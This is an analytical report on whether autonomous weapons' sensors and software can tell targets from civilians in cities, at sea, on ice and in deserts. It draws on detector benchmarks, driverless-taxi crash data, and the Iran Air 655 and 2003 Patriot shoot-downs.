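Researchers are trying to improve the detection of partly hidden people. *DensePed-Lite* (2026) reports that its improvements come mostly on such people, and that it separates neighbouring people whom an earlier detector blurs together. Onyenweaku and colleagues tested three standard remedies across 81 trained models: adding estimated depth, masking parts of people during training, and making the network focus on the visible parts. None improved detection on unfamiliar data in the versions they tested, some of which they ran only once. Masking raised average precision on the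 hardest KITTI cases by four points but did not help on CityPersons.

They then tried the more modest task of recognising when a detected person is partly hidden. Software can estimate a person's distance from their height in the picture, or from a depth map that gives the distance to the nearest surface. In one KITTI image, a pedestrian's height implied a distance of 20.8 metres, but the depth map gave 13.6 because a nearer object covered part of the person. When one person was heavily hidden and another fully visible, comparing these estimates correctly identified the hidden one 91 per cent of the time. A weapon could use this method to flag detections as less reliable. The method can't help with the 27 per cent whom the detector missed, because it only checks people who have already been detected.

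### The view from above

A drone can see over parked cars and garden walls, but roofs, trees and awnings hide people from it. People also look small and squashed from above. *Person Recognition in Aerial Surveillance* (2025), a survey of the past decade, reports that one older detector was half as accurate on drone images as on ordinary photographs.

Venkat and Anjali (2026), in *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints*, flew a drone over a trail beside some trees, a much easier setting than a city. They used a generous measure, counting a person as covered if that person was among the 16 strongest candidates in a frame. With the best settings, a detector covered a walker in red on pale gravel in 92 per cent of frames from 117 metres up. But when a person in earth-coloured clothes lay still in the open or partly under trees, no detector covered them in more than 7.5 per cent of frames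 from heights of 60 to 117 metres. A bright vest raised the best figures to 95 per cent at 60 metres and 100 per cent at 90, but only 33 per cent at 117.

The test involved one site and one or two people, and clothing, pose, height and cover all changed together, so it can't show which mattered most. But civilians hiding from a battle are likely to keep still and under cover, and few wear bright vests.

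The settings that worked best at 117 metres covered the walker in only 4 per cent of frames at 9 metres, where the person filled much more of the picture. A loitering munition passes through all these heights as it dives. Unless it changes its settings on the way down, it may stop detecting people as it gets close to them.

Venkat and Anjali also tested their detectors on mountain-search photographs. When they set a threshold at one location to limit false alarms, the standard detector produced 1.7 to 3.4 times as many false alarms as intended at new locations. An earlier detector that they discuss had found 84 per cent of people on a benchmark. But on 18,759 frames from a real search, it gave no useful lead, missed members of the search team and labelled bushes and rocks as people.

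### Short sight lines and broken tracks

Buildings also reduce the time available to observe a person. Suppose a drone flies straight across a street at a height of 100 metres and a speed of 20 metres per second. The street is 15 metres wide, with buildings 15 metres high on both sides. A person in the middle of the street is in view only while the drone is within 50 metres of them horizontally, so the drone can see them for five seconds. On open ground, a drone that could recognise people from 500 metres away would have the same person in view for nearly 50 seconds, which may be long enough to see that a long object on their shoulder is a pipe and not a weapon.

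*CosFly-VLA* (2026) describes repeated obstruction by buildings and trees as a frequent cause of tracking failures when drones fly low over cities. Tracking software typically predicts where a hidden vehicle should reappear, then checks whether what emerges is in the right place and looks similar. In *Detector-Integrated Multi-Cue Association for Occlusion-Aware UAV Multi-Object Tracking* (2026), this worked for vehicles that briefly passed behind a tree, a van or the roof of a toll station. But when a vehicle stayed hidden for 50 frames, less than two seconds at normal video speed, the software treated it as a new object once it reappeared.

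That is the safer mistake, provided the weapon then classifies the vehicle from scratch. Transferring a hidden tank's label to whatever comes out next is more dangerous. A designer can make such transfers rarer by having the software drop a track sooner, but it will then lose track of more tanks.

A second camera helps with obstruction but does not solve the problem. *VL-UniTrack* (2026), which combines views from a drone and from the ground, located its target precisely in 77 per cent of cases on sequences with full obstruction, compared with 96 per cent on sequences where the target left the picture. *Architecture and evaluation protocol for transformer-based visual object tracking in UAV applications* (2026) points out that the usual collections of drone video contain few sequences with obstruction, so tests may well understate the problem.

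### Radar echoes and lost satellite positions

Radar can work in darkness and fog, but flat walls and parked vehicles reflect its signals. Suppose a radar pulse travels 30 metres to a bus and part of it bounces off a building on the way back, making the return journey 50 metres. The radar halves the total of 80 metres and registers a second object, known as a ghost, 40 metres away in the direction of the building. Software can remove many ghosts by checking whether they move like mirror images of real objects, but a city street has many surfaces and the echoes overlap.

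The same reflections also cause errors in satellite positioning. A receiver calculates its position from how long signals take to arrive from at least four satellites. Tall buildings block the signals from some satellites and reflect the signals from others. If a signal travels an extra 30 metres because it bounces off a façade, the satellite seems 30 metres farther away than it is, and the calculated position can shift by a similar distance.

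A 30-metre position error would hardly matter on a glacier, but in a city it can put the weapon on the wrong side of a street or place a hospital outside the zone that the user told the weapon to avoid. Cameras and motion sensors can correct the position, and a weapon built for places with heavy jamming probably needs them anyway. But the correction depends on recognising the surroundings, which is harder after shelling has changed them.

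### People who arrive after the decision

A munition that commits to its target from 200 metres away and dives at 50 metres per second takes four seconds to arrive, in which time a running child can cover 12 metres. On open ground, the weapon could have detected anyone within 12 metres of the target before it began to dive, but in a street the child may come out of a doorway, where no detector could have picked them up earlier.

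A car has the same problem but can brake. Feifel and colleagues calculate that a car travelling at 30 kilometres an hour on a slippery road needs about 22 metres to stop, including a safety margin. Even braking too late makes the collision less severe. A munition that keeps checking for people during its dive can turn away, but it still has to come down somewhere, and in a dense district there may be people at every alternative impact point. Its designer could have it climb again if it has enough power, or disarm its warhead if the fuse allows it.

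### What a perfect detector could not know

Suppose a weapon perceives every person and object correctly. In one district it finds 300 people with rifles. Two hundred are enemy fighters, and the other 100 are police officers, guards and shopkeepers protecting their stock, none of whom are taking part in the fighting. If the weapon's target profile is "person with a rifle", a third of the people it attacks will be civilians, even though a test of its perception would find no errors.

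This ambiguity arises because the law protects people according to their role and conduct. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities, and fighters gain protection when they surrender or are too badly wounded to fight. A school or hotel may look no different after it becomes a military objective, which happens when its use contributes effectively to military action and attacking it offers a definite advantage at the time.

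A generalised target profile needs some feature that all targets share and non-targets lack. Many warships have such features, but fighters in a city who wear no uniform do not. Adding more features to the profile doesn't solve this. If it includes a type of backpack, the fighters can stop carrying it, while civilians, who don't know what the profile contains, will keep carrying theirs.

People can't tell a stranger's status from video either, as CNA's cases of girls with sickles and a farmer in a ditch show. But a person can consult other sources, keep watching or decide not to attack. Software can also use other sources. According to Wood and colleagues, Israel's Lavender system scores people by their patterns of phone use, their social media connections and how often they change address. Such data can mislead, because families who have fled their homes also change address often.

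### What is known about Ukraine, Gaza, Libya and Sudan

Lavender and Gospel are decision-support tools rather than autonomous weapons, because they recommend targets and do not attack them. Gospel recommends buildings and other structures. Most public information about Lavender comes from journalists' interviews with Israeli intelligence analysts. Israel maintains that a person must approve every attack. If that person approves a recommendation after a brief glance, civilians may be in about as much danger as they would be from an autonomous weapon. But the case is evidence about how people use recommendations, and we can learn little from it about how a weapon identifies objects on a street.

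In Ukraine it is harder to tell which drones count as autonomous weapons. Wood and colleagues describe "last mile" modules that take over when jamming cuts the link between a drone and its operator. The ICRC would not count the drone as an autonomous weapon if the module only follows a vehicle the operator has already picked, but would if the module can find its own target, at least for those last seconds. Manufacturers often don't specify which of these their modules do, and their descriptions are advertisements rather than records of what happened in a particular town.

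The best-known case from Libya involves the Kargu-2, a Turkish loitering munition. A United Nations panel of experts wrote in 2021 that forces there had used such weapons against retreating fighters the year before, and described the weapons as lethal autonomous weapons. The panel did not establish that a Kargu-2 had chosen its own target in any particular attack, and the manufacturer replied that an operator has to approve each attack. The targets were retreating troops and convoys, so even a confirmed case would provide little evidence about errors in cities.

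| Place | What sources describe | What remains unconfirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | Modules that complete an attack after the link fails | How often they choose targets themselves, and where |
| Gaza | Tools that recommend people and buildings as targets | Attacks by weapons that chose their own targets |
| Libya | Use of a munition that can reportedly work without a link | Whether it did so in any particular attack |
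| Sudan | Drone attacks by both sides | Whether any of the drones selected targets |

GIGA (2026), a policy paper from the German Institute for Global and Area Studies, goes much further, claiming that autonomous weapons are already in use in Ukraine, Gaza and Sudan and "cannot reliably distinguish civilians from combatants" in complicated urban surroundings. The paper gives little support for this as an account of what has happened. Its table of existing systems gives two examples from Ukraine, the Switchblade and the Shahed-136, and classes both as having a human in the loop. The table names no weapon in Gaza or Sudan, and the paper offers no test results for the claim.

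The claim is stronger as a judgement about what the technology can do. It is very probably right for weapons that target people, because sensors often can't detect a person's status in a city at all. GIGA similarly argues that a machine without real understanding of context can't tell a fighter from a civilian. But the claim covers all autonomous weapons, including those that attack only tanks or radars, which have an easier task. Measurements are needed to establish whether they perform it reliably enough in a street. The results for hidden pedestrians suggest that such weapons would overlook many of the people nearby.

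### Driverless taxis in dense cities

The best evidence that machines can cope with cities comes from Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) compared these taxis with human drivers for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. They read crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They found 64 in about 50 million driverless miles. Smart Cities Dive reported the rate as 1.28 per million miles, 68 per cent lower than the 4.06 for human drivers.

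In its own comparison, which covered 271 million driverless miles by June 2026, Waymo reports 95 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers would have had over the same distance. It also reports 93 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, with 7 instead of an expected 93. According to Waymo, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed study by its staff, had found a 92 per cent reduction in such crashes over 56.7 million miles.

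The table shows Waymo's rates per million miles of crashes with any injury, and the difference that IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives for all police-reportable crashes.

| City | Waymo, injury crashes | Human drivers, injury crashes | IIHS, all reportable crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 76% lower |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 71% lower |
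| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 4% higher (small sample) |
| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 | not included |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 35% lower |

By Waymo's figures, human drivers have more than three times as many injury crashes per mile in San Francisco as in sprawling Phoenix, while Waymo's rate is only a fifth higher. This seriously challenges the idea that dense cities must make machines much more dangerous. The IIHS figures are less favorable to Waymo, with a much smaller advantage over human drivers in San Francisco. The two studies count different kinds of crash over different periods. Waymo also adjusts the human rates for the parts of each city where its cars drive, while IIHS uses rates for the whole urban area, which probably makes Waymo look worse if its cars spend more time in busy districts.

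Empty cars make injury rates harder to compare. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) found that 52 per cent of driverless crashes involved a car with no passengers, so there were fewer people to hurt. Among the more serious crashes, someone was injured in 28 per cent of those with driverless cars and 66 per cent of those with human drivers. Counting only driverless cars with passengers raises the 28 per cent to 44 per cent, which removes about two fifths of the gap. But the lack of passengers can't explain why driverless taxis injure so few pedestrians.

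This record is consistent with the test in which a detector missed 27 per cent of largely hidden people, because the taxis have better sensors and newer software than the test used, and they don't depend on a single picture. If a detector missed someone in 27 per cent of frames and the misses were independent, the chance of missing them in ten frames in a row would be about two in a million. The misses are not independent when the same van hides the person throughout, but the car can then slow down until it has a better view.

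### What the taxis have and weapons lack

Jang's crash data suggest how much stopping helps. When cars travelling straight ahead on crossing roads collided, the driverless car was already stationary in 20 per cent of cases, compared with 0.4 per cent for human-driven cars. In sideswipes between vehicles going the same way, the figures were 65 and 6 per cent. The data don't show why the cars had stopped, but they are consistent with a machine that waits when it is unsure.

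A munition can wait only until its power runs out, and waiting also has military drawbacks that delaying a taxi passenger doesn't. Other conditions that help the taxis are harder to reproduce in a war.

| Condition | Driverless taxi | Autonomous weapon in a city |
|---|---|---|
| Maps | Detailed, made in advance and updated | Often old, and the fighting changes the streets |
| Area | The company picks it and can suspend service | The enemy has a say in where the fighting happens |
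| Doubt | Slow down, stop or ask for remote help | Hold fire for a while, perhaps without a radio link |
| Other people | Mostly predictable, with little reason to deceive | Some hide, disguise themselves or jam the sensors |
| Task | Avoid hitting anyone | Decide what to attack and whom to spare |

These differences depend on the weapon. A fixed gun that defends a base from incoming rockets has several of the taxi's advantages, but a munition sent to find and attack vehicles in an enemy-held town has almost none.

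Even driverless taxis have trouble when a street changes. In June 2026 Waymo recalled cars because a software fault let them enter closed roadworks, and in November California barred them from its freeways after similar incidents, according to Albeu's *SHBA-ja heton Waymo-n pasi robotaksitë dyshohet se nuk ndalojnë pranë autobusëve shkollorë* (2026). A town under bombardment has many closed roads, with no cones to mark them.

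Self-driving cars can also detect an object correctly and then apply the wrong rule to it. American law generally requires drivers to wait while a school bus's red lights are flashing. Waymo's cars slowed or stopped for such buses and then drove past. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents under investigation happened after Waymo finished installing a software fix in November 2025. Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026. The school bus rule is far simpler than the law on who may be attacked, and flashing lights show drivers when it applies.

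The last row of the table probably matters most. A driverless taxi has to avoid everyone, so it doesn't need to distinguish soldiers from civilians. Its record is good evidence that a machine can detect people in a busy street and keep away from them, but no evidence that it can choose which of them to attack. The record is therefore also good evidence that a detector which blocks attacks near people could work much better than the older tests suggest.

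## Sea, ice and desert: fewer civilians, but not always easier to see

Targets should be easier to distinguish at sea, on ice and in the desert because few civilians are there. CNA named the underwater and air-defence domains as places where civilians are rare or easy to identify. Most of the evidence comes from the sea and the air above it. It supports the claim for large military targets, but much less for the small boats, survivors and airliners that a weapon has to spare.

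### Why the sea seems easier

Sparrow and Lucas argue in *When Robots Rule the Waves?* (2016) that if robots can ever distinguish lawful targets anywhere, it will be on and under the sea. Sparrow is a philosopher who helped found a committee for robot arms control, and Lucas is an emeritus professor at the US Naval Academy. Their agreement here is more interesting because they disagree about how far machines will be able to make ethical judgements.

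The sea contains fewer potential targets than the land, and most are large metal ships. Sparrow and Lucas think radar and sonar distinguish military from civilian vessels better than the available sensors distinguish targets on land. Fighters also can't mingle with civilians as easily as in a town, because people at sea travel in ships, and usually a whole ship either takes part in the war or doesn't.

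A weapon can also often observe a ship for a long time. At 20 knots, a ship takes about half an hour to cross 20 kilometres of open water, whereas the drone in the street example had a person in view for five seconds.

The argument is strongest under water, where there is almost no commercial traffic. Few civilian submarines resemble military ones in size or sound, and most of them work around oil rigs and cables. The argument is weaker on the surface, because merchant ships and ferries keep sailing in wartime and no front line separates them from warships. Over the sea, its strength depends on airline routes, which can be very busy.

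### Waves, glare and small boats

A ship's radar sends out pulses and measures the echoes. Waves also reflect the pulses, and these unwanted echoes are called sea clutter. Suppose the radar beam is 1 degree wide and the radar can separate objects whose distances from it differ by at least 15 metres. At 10 kilometres, each patch it measures covers about 2,600 square metres of water. Engineers express the strength of an echo as an area, called the radar cross-section. If each square metre of rough sea contributes 0.001 square metres, the whole patch has a radar cross-section of about 2.6 square metres.

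In an invented example, a steel warship with a radar cross-section of 5,000 square metres returns an echo nearly 2,000 times as strong as that of the water around it, while a fibreglass fishing boat with a cross-section of 2 square metres returns a weaker echo than the water does. At 2 kilometres, the patch of water is only a fifth as large, and the boat's echo is about four times as strong as the water's. In practice, the water's echo also varies with the wind and the angle of the beam. A radar that is excellent at finding warships can therefore still miss a fishing boat beside one.

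Clutter can also cause false positives, because a steep or breaking wave may briefly return an echo as strong as a small boat's. The same radar, searching out to 20 kilometres in all directions, would examine about 480,000 patches in each sweep. If only one patch in a million produced a false alarm, a radar that sweeps every three seconds would still report about ten nonexistent objects a minute on an empty sea. Most of these false alarms disappear by the next sweep, so tracking software can discard them by waiting, but it may also discard a real boat that keeps dropping into the troughs between waves.

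Cameras have a similar weakness. Suppose a camera spreads 1,920 pixels across a 60-degree view. A 150-metre frigate seen from the side is at least 32 pixels wide out to about 8.6 kilometres, but a 10-metre fishing boat is that wide only out to about 570 metres. For an uncrewed boat with its camera 2 metres above the water, the horizon is only about 5 kilometres away, and waves will often block even that view.

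Sunlight reflecting off waves makes a band of glare that can hide a boat completely. Fog is common at sea because it forms when mild, moist air crosses colder water, and it hides more at long range. *Navigational Safety of Marine Surface Vehicles in Restricted Visibility* (2026), a review, adds that water texture, reflections, rain and cluttered shorelines easily disturb the image features used to detect small objects. These conditions can also make a detector's confidence scores unreliable, so a weapon designed to hold fire when those scores are low may not do so when it should.

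### What maritime detectors achieve

*4th Workshop on Maritime Computer Vision (MaCVi)* (Kiefer, Augustin and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a competition in which one task was to find vessels and navigational objects such as buoys in 381 thermal images from German, British and Dutch waters. The winner's average precision was 83 per cent when a predicted box had to overlap the true one by at least half. It was 49 per cent on the official score, which averages over stricter overlap requirements. About 63 per cent of the labelled objects were smaller than 32 by 32 pixels, and small objects remained the main difficulty for every team.

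The winning method combined six detectors and needed about 100 seconds per image on a powerful processor. A ship at 20 knots covers a kilometre in that time. The organisers' detector processed about 32 images a second, but its average precision was only 63 per cent, even with the easier overlap requirement. The winning team had used the test images, without their labels, in training. This is legitimate, but it probably made the winning score higher than the method would achieve on an unfamiliar sea.

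In another task, software had to outline everything in 1,203 images taken from small uncrewed boats. The score, panoptic quality, is calculated for each type of object:

Panoptic quality = total overlap of the matched outlines ÷ (matches + ½ false alarms + ½ misses)

The organisers ran the best existing method for comparison. It scored 95 per cent on water, sky and fixed obstacles, but only 43 per cent on things that move or float, such as boats, buoys, swimmers and animals. No competing team beat its overall score of 57 per cent, although the top two did better at night and in heavy reflections.

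Ships are easier to detect in familiar waters. *Frame-to-Panorama Localization and Context-Aware Sampling for Scene-Specific Ship Detection* (2026) reports an average precision of 95 per cent for a detector trained on the marina it watches. The detector still sometimes missed vessels in extreme sun glare and larger vessels of kinds absent from its training images. A navy could train a weapon this way on images of its own harbour, but it could hardly do the same for an enemy's harbour.

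None of these tests measures whether software can tell warships from other ships. *WUTDet* (Liang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) presents over 100,000 images containing 381,378 ships, all labelled "ship". That label is enough for avoiding collisions, and about a third of the ships are too small in the image for anyone to label their type reliably. *WUTDet* also lists an older collection that sorts military and civilian ships into 13 types, but only a reduced version with two categories is available, and nearly three quarters of the ships in it appear large. Good results on such images would show that software can recognise a warship at close range, but wouldn't show that it can do so at the distances where most ships first appear.

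### Who is at sea

The law of naval warfare protects many of the people and vessels that a weapon may encounter. As in cities, the weapon's sensors often can't measure the feature that entitles a person or vessel to protection.

| Who or what | When they have protection | Why recognition is hard |
|---|---|---|
| Coastal fishing boats | While they only fish | Small, often made of wood or fibreglass |
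| Merchant ships | Unless they contribute effectively to military action | Cargo and passengers are out of sight |
| Neutral warships | While their state stays out of the war | Several navies may use the same class of ship |
| Hospital ships | While they do no harm to the enemy | Radar and sonar can't register white paint or red crosses |
| Ships that have surrendered | From the time they clearly signal it | The hull and its radar echo are unchanged |
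| Shipwrecked crews | While they refrain from fighting | A head or a raft is tiny and waves hide it |
| Airliners | Unless they become military objectives | They share the sky with military aircraft |

Many ships broadcast their identity and position over a radio system called AIS. This helps, but warships often switch it off, crews can send false data and many small boats don't carry it. *In-orbit demonstration of object-based change detection applied to the maritime domain* (2026) used position and size to match ships between successive satellite images, including one ship that broadcast no AIS signal. In anchorages with more than 50 vessels, similar ships lay so close together that correct matches were hard to tell from false ones. Ships are sparse on average across the sea, but they gather in ports, straits and anchorages, where navies have reasons to fight.

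Sparrow and Lucas consider neutral warships, surrender and merchant ships serious obstacles to autonomous attacks, and they add a fourth, ships too badly damaged to fight. Such a ship may also be unable to signal surrender, and they argue that attacking it could be immoral even if it were legal. Letting the weapon attack only ships that are firing would prevent many mistakes, but the weapon would lose much of its military value, for example in keeping an enemy out of an area. They also suggest that warships might one day carry a "surrender beacon" that autonomous weapons could detect.

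The duty to notice a surrender depends partly on whether the machine counts as a weapon or as a vessel. If a ship surrenders after a submarine has launched a torpedo at it, the sinking is tragic but not a crime. Firing from a vessel on a ship that has already clearly surrendered is a war crime. An armed robot that patrols for weeks resembles a vessel more than a torpedo, and Sparrow and Lucas doubt that its user could excuse an attack on a surrendered ship on the grounds that the enemy had not surrendered when the patrol began.

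Navies also have a duty to rescue people in the water after a battle when this poses no serious danger to their own vessels. An uncrewed vessel puts no crew at risk, so the duty might be stricter when a navy uses one, but few designers would give it room for survivors. It could at least release life rafts or a locator beacon. Without these, a lawful attack far from land may leave people to drown whom a crewed ship would have rescued.

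### Under water

Light and radio waves travel only short distances in seawater, so submarine hunters rely on sound. Passive sonar picks up the noise of engines and propellers. For example, a four-bladed propeller turning twice a second throbs at 8 hertz, and such rhythms help identify the type of vessel. But the rhythms change with speed, load and damage, and a modern submarine running slowly on batteries may make hardly any noise.

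Sound also bends towards colder water, where it travels more slowly. A warm surface layer can therefore leave a zone beneath it that little sound from above reaches, where a submarine can hide. Near coasts, noise from ships and animals masks faint signals, and echoes from the seabed make one source seem like several. Active sonar sends out pulses, but wrecks, rocks, whales and shoals of fish also return echoes, and each pulse reveals the weapon's position.

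Few civilians are under water, so a mistake is more likely to hit a neutral or friendly submarine. These submarines stay silent for the same reason enemy ones do, and can't answer a request to identify themselves without revealing their position. Navies can assign their own submarines to separate areas, but they can't control where neutral ones go.

The best evidence that underwater autonomy can be acceptable is the record of CAPTOR, an American mine moored to the seabed. It detects a submarine by its acoustic signature and launches a torpedo without a human decision at that moment. Versions have been in use since 1979, and Sparrow and Lucas knew of no civilian deaths from it by 2016. They caution that CAPTOR stays in one place and that surface crews have little reason to fear it. A roaming weapon that also attacked surface ships might keep merchant ships in port even if its error rate were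 very low. The lack of known civilian deaths is also weak evidence of accuracy without figures for how often these mines were active and what passed near them.

A person could approve doubtful attacks, but the weapon would have to transmit its data and wait for a reply, which could give away its position. It would also have to recognise that a case was doubtful, which may be as hard as identifying the target. Sparrow and Lucas note that the duty of precaution might nevertheless require an uncrewed submarine to risk detection by surfacing or using active sonar to identify a ship, because it has no lives aboard. Navies could object that losing the submarine would endanger the forces that depend on it.

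### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that combines radar, computers and missiles. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) could compare the crew's memories with the system's recordings second by second.

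The flight left 27 minutes late from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that civilian and military aircraft shared. Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters there. The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and intelligence reports had warned of an attack that weekend. The ship's radar detected the airliner almost as soon as it took off. About seven minutes later the captain decided to fire, having known of the possible threat for only about four minutes.

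| | What the records showed | What the crew believed |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | Climbing throughout, to 13,500 feet | Descending towards the ship |
| Identification signal | The airliner's assigned code throughout | A military code that Iranian F-14s used |
| Route | Within its 20-mile-wide airway | Suspiciously far from the centre line |
| Timetable | A scheduled flight, running late | No flight due |

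Sea air probably caused the false identification by letting the equipment that reads identification signals pick up signals from too far away. Layers of humid air over the Gulf had formed a duct, which bends radio waves along the surface and carries them much farther than usual. An operator had pointed the equipment at the airfield, and its range setting did not follow the airliner automatically. Investigators thought it might have picked up a military aircraft on the ground there. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* states outright that the operator matched that aircraft's signal to the airliner.

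A sailor checked the timetable but overlooked the flight, partly because the room was dark, the flight was late and the two airports were in different time zones. The crew also broadcast warnings on military and civilian emergency frequencies and received no answer, but investigators found that the warnings American ships used did not make clear which aircraft they were meant for.

Investigators could not fully explain why the crew believed the airliner was descending. The operator who repeatedly reported a descent had the correct altitude on a console, and the officer advising the captain did not check the altitude. The large shared screens did not show it. Medical specialists suggested that, under stress, the crew had fitted the data to the attack they expected.

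Recent experience may have encouraged that expectation, because American ships in the area had rarely challenged airliners, even though airliners were common there. In the month before, the ships had challenged 150 aircraft, of which 125 were Iranian military aircraft and only two were airliners. Yet in one week that July, the control centre in Oman handled at least 1,775 commercial flights, and air routes covered more than half of the Gulf.

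This was a human decision, and the investigation concluded that Aegis had worked as designed and recorded accurate data. A machine that used the recorded altitude would not have classified the airliner as descending, but it is less clear that it would have held its fire. General George Crist, who headed the responsible command, thought that the last false report of a descent might have been pivotal. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff doubted it, since an unidentified aircraft from a military airfield was closing on the ship and not answering. A weapon with those criteria in its target profile could have fired on the same airliner even with perfect altitude data.

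The case is therefore only partial evidence for or against autonomous weapons. Automation can prevent a misread altitude, but it can also match a signal to the wrong aircraft faster than anyone can check. *Meaning-less Human Control* groups the case with the airliners shot down over Ukraine in 2014 and Iran in 2020, and with the Patriot incidents, as examples of problems in how people and machines interact.

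The chairman also wrote that Aegis's long radar range, which normally gives a crew time to think, was much less useful so close to an airfield. This, he wrote, was "not the fault of the system but geography". A weapon might have half an hour to observe a ship on the open ocean but only a few minutes to identify an aircraft over a narrow gulf.

### The Patriot shoot-downs of 2003

Many people can still be at risk of mistaken attack in a sky with few civilians. During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot missiles destroyed two allied aircraft. The first, on 22 March, was a British Tornado descending to its base in Kuwait. The battery fired in self-defence after its computer misidentified the aircraft as a radar-homing missile, and both crew members died.

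According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the criteria for such missiles were very broad because they covered many models from around the world. The board of inquiry thought they should have covered only the known threat in Iraq. The criteria also fitted an aircraft on an ordinary landing approach.

The aircraft's identification equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not display, so it never replied to the Patriot's signal. A simpler, unencrypted identification system might have helped, but the Patriot battery had not loaded the codes for it. Planners had also set the return route without considering where the Patriots could fire.

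The crew had about a minute to decide and were trained to fire early and trust the system. The inquiry concluded that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Having a person involved added little protection. An autonomous weapon with the same criteria would presumably have fired too, unless its designers had made it wait for more data.

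The Register (2004) recounted that on 2 April a Patriot battery shot down an American F/A-18 returning to its aircraft carrier, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The Defense Science Board also described a third incident, in which the crew of an American aircraft mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and attacked it. The board recommended safe corridors for returning aircraft and observed that a battery could be isolated on the battlefield, with poor links to other air-defence systems.

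CNA reports that friendly fire caused 17 per cent of American casualties in major combat in Iraq in 2003.

Clear skies and open water make an object easier to detect, but they do not show which side it belongs to. The Patriot's radar tracked the Tornado well enough to hit it, and neither fog nor dust caused the mistake. A sharper radar picture would have helped only if the software had used it to distinguish an aircraft from a missile.

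### Ice and desert

A thermal camera can very easily detect a tank on bare ice while its engine is running, but after a night with the engine off, the hull may be almost as cold as its surroundings. In what pilots call a whiteout, light bounces between an overcast sky and the snow until there are no shadows and the ground and horizon merge into the same white. This can happen in clear air, so a visibility measurement may not detect it.

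A whiteout impairs navigation as well as recognition. Many drones estimate their movement by following spots on the ground from one image to the next, and smooth snow has none. Stereo cameras measure distance by matching the same details in two images, so they fail for the same reason. Lidar doesn't need such details, but blowing snow can produce false reflections and hide the surface.

Deserts have more texture, but objects there can be hard to pick out with heat sensors. By day the sand may be hotter than a person, who then appears as a dark shape rather than a bright one. As the ground warms and cools, it usually matches the temperature of a parked vehicle twice a day, and for a while the vehicle almost disappears from a thermal image. Software trained on warm objects against cool ground could therefore work well at midnight but badly at dusk.

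Hot air rising from the ground also bends light unevenly, which makes distant objects shimmer. If the shimmer blurred every point by a tenth of a milliradian, the blur would be 5 centimetres wide at 500 metres and half a metre wide at 5 kilometres. Half a metre is enough to hide a standing person but not a seven-metre tank. The weapon might then recognise the tank but fail to detect the people beside it, much as radar in rough seas can register a warship but miss a fishing boat. Dust hides both tanks and people from cameras.

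Training images of glaciers and dune fields are even rarer than those of snowy roads, and there are too few published measurements of target recognition in either setting to give an error rate. A military that collected its own images would need to include whiteouts, dust and different times of day.

The desert has fewer people than a busy strait, but they are not spread evenly. Herders, traders, refugees and armies all depend on wells and tracks. A map that shows one person per hundred square kilometres is little help in predicting who will be at a particular well when a convoy stops there.

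A glacier is therefore a safer place for an autonomous weapon because almost no one is there, regardless of how well the weapon's sensors work. A whiteout could raise the error rate far more than fog did in the worked comparison, and no civilians would be harmed as long as the glacier stayed empty. If six researchers skied across it, their safety would depend on a detector that may never have encountered a person in a whiteout. Years without a civilian casualty would not show that the weapon could detect them, because even a weapon that fired at every dark rock would harm no civilians on an empty glacier.

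## Whether a weapon can be kept within the conditions it was approved for

Any limit on where autonomous weapons may operate depends on a person or device noticing when conditions there change and stopping the weapon in time. For example, if six researchers ski onto an empty glacier after a commander has launched a weapon there, the conditions that made the launch acceptable no longer hold, even though the weapon is still in the approved area.

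### What an operational design domain would state

Makers of self-driving cars face a similar problem. They specify an operational design domain, the conditions in which the system is designed to work. SAE International, an engineering body whose definitions the car industry uses, counts geography, weather, time of day, roads and traffic among these conditions. A driverless taxi's domain might cover the streets of one city in any weather except snow and thick fog. If conditions no longer fit the domain during a trip, the car has to reach a safe state by itself, usually by pulling over.

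A weapon's domain would also have to cover targets and civilians. This one is for an invented anti-tank munition.

| Condition | Example of a limit | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Area | A square of 4 by 4 kilometres | Satellite positioning, motion sensors |
| Duration | 2 hours from launch | Onboard clock |
| Weather | Visibility above 2 kilometres, no falling snow | Visibility sensor, forecast |
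| Light | Daylight only | Light sensor, clock |
| Target type | Two models of tank | Target-recognition software |
| Civilian presence | Nobody within 300 metres of the target | Surveillance before launch, person detector |

A weapon cannot confirm that no civilians are present, because a person detector reports only the people it finds. Limits on area and duration partly substitute for that check. A commander who wants to avoid civilians limits where and how long the weapon searches, because the weapon can check both. For example, a cheap clock can measure two hours to within a second.

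The approved domain also has to specify combinations of conditions. If a weapon has passed tests only in fog by day and in clear air at night, a form that lists weather and light separately would still permit its use in fog at night.

### What changes between activation and strike

In the Lieber Institute's *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025), Charles Trumbull, a law professor and former US State Department lawyer, separates doubt about whether the weapon will identify its target correctly from doubt about when and where it will strike. He gives the example of a munition that searches 100 square miles for tanks for 24 hours. It might hit a tank in an open field where fighting is under way, or the same tank as it drives through a town. A commander who doesn't know which will happen may be unable to weigh the civilian harm against the military advantage.

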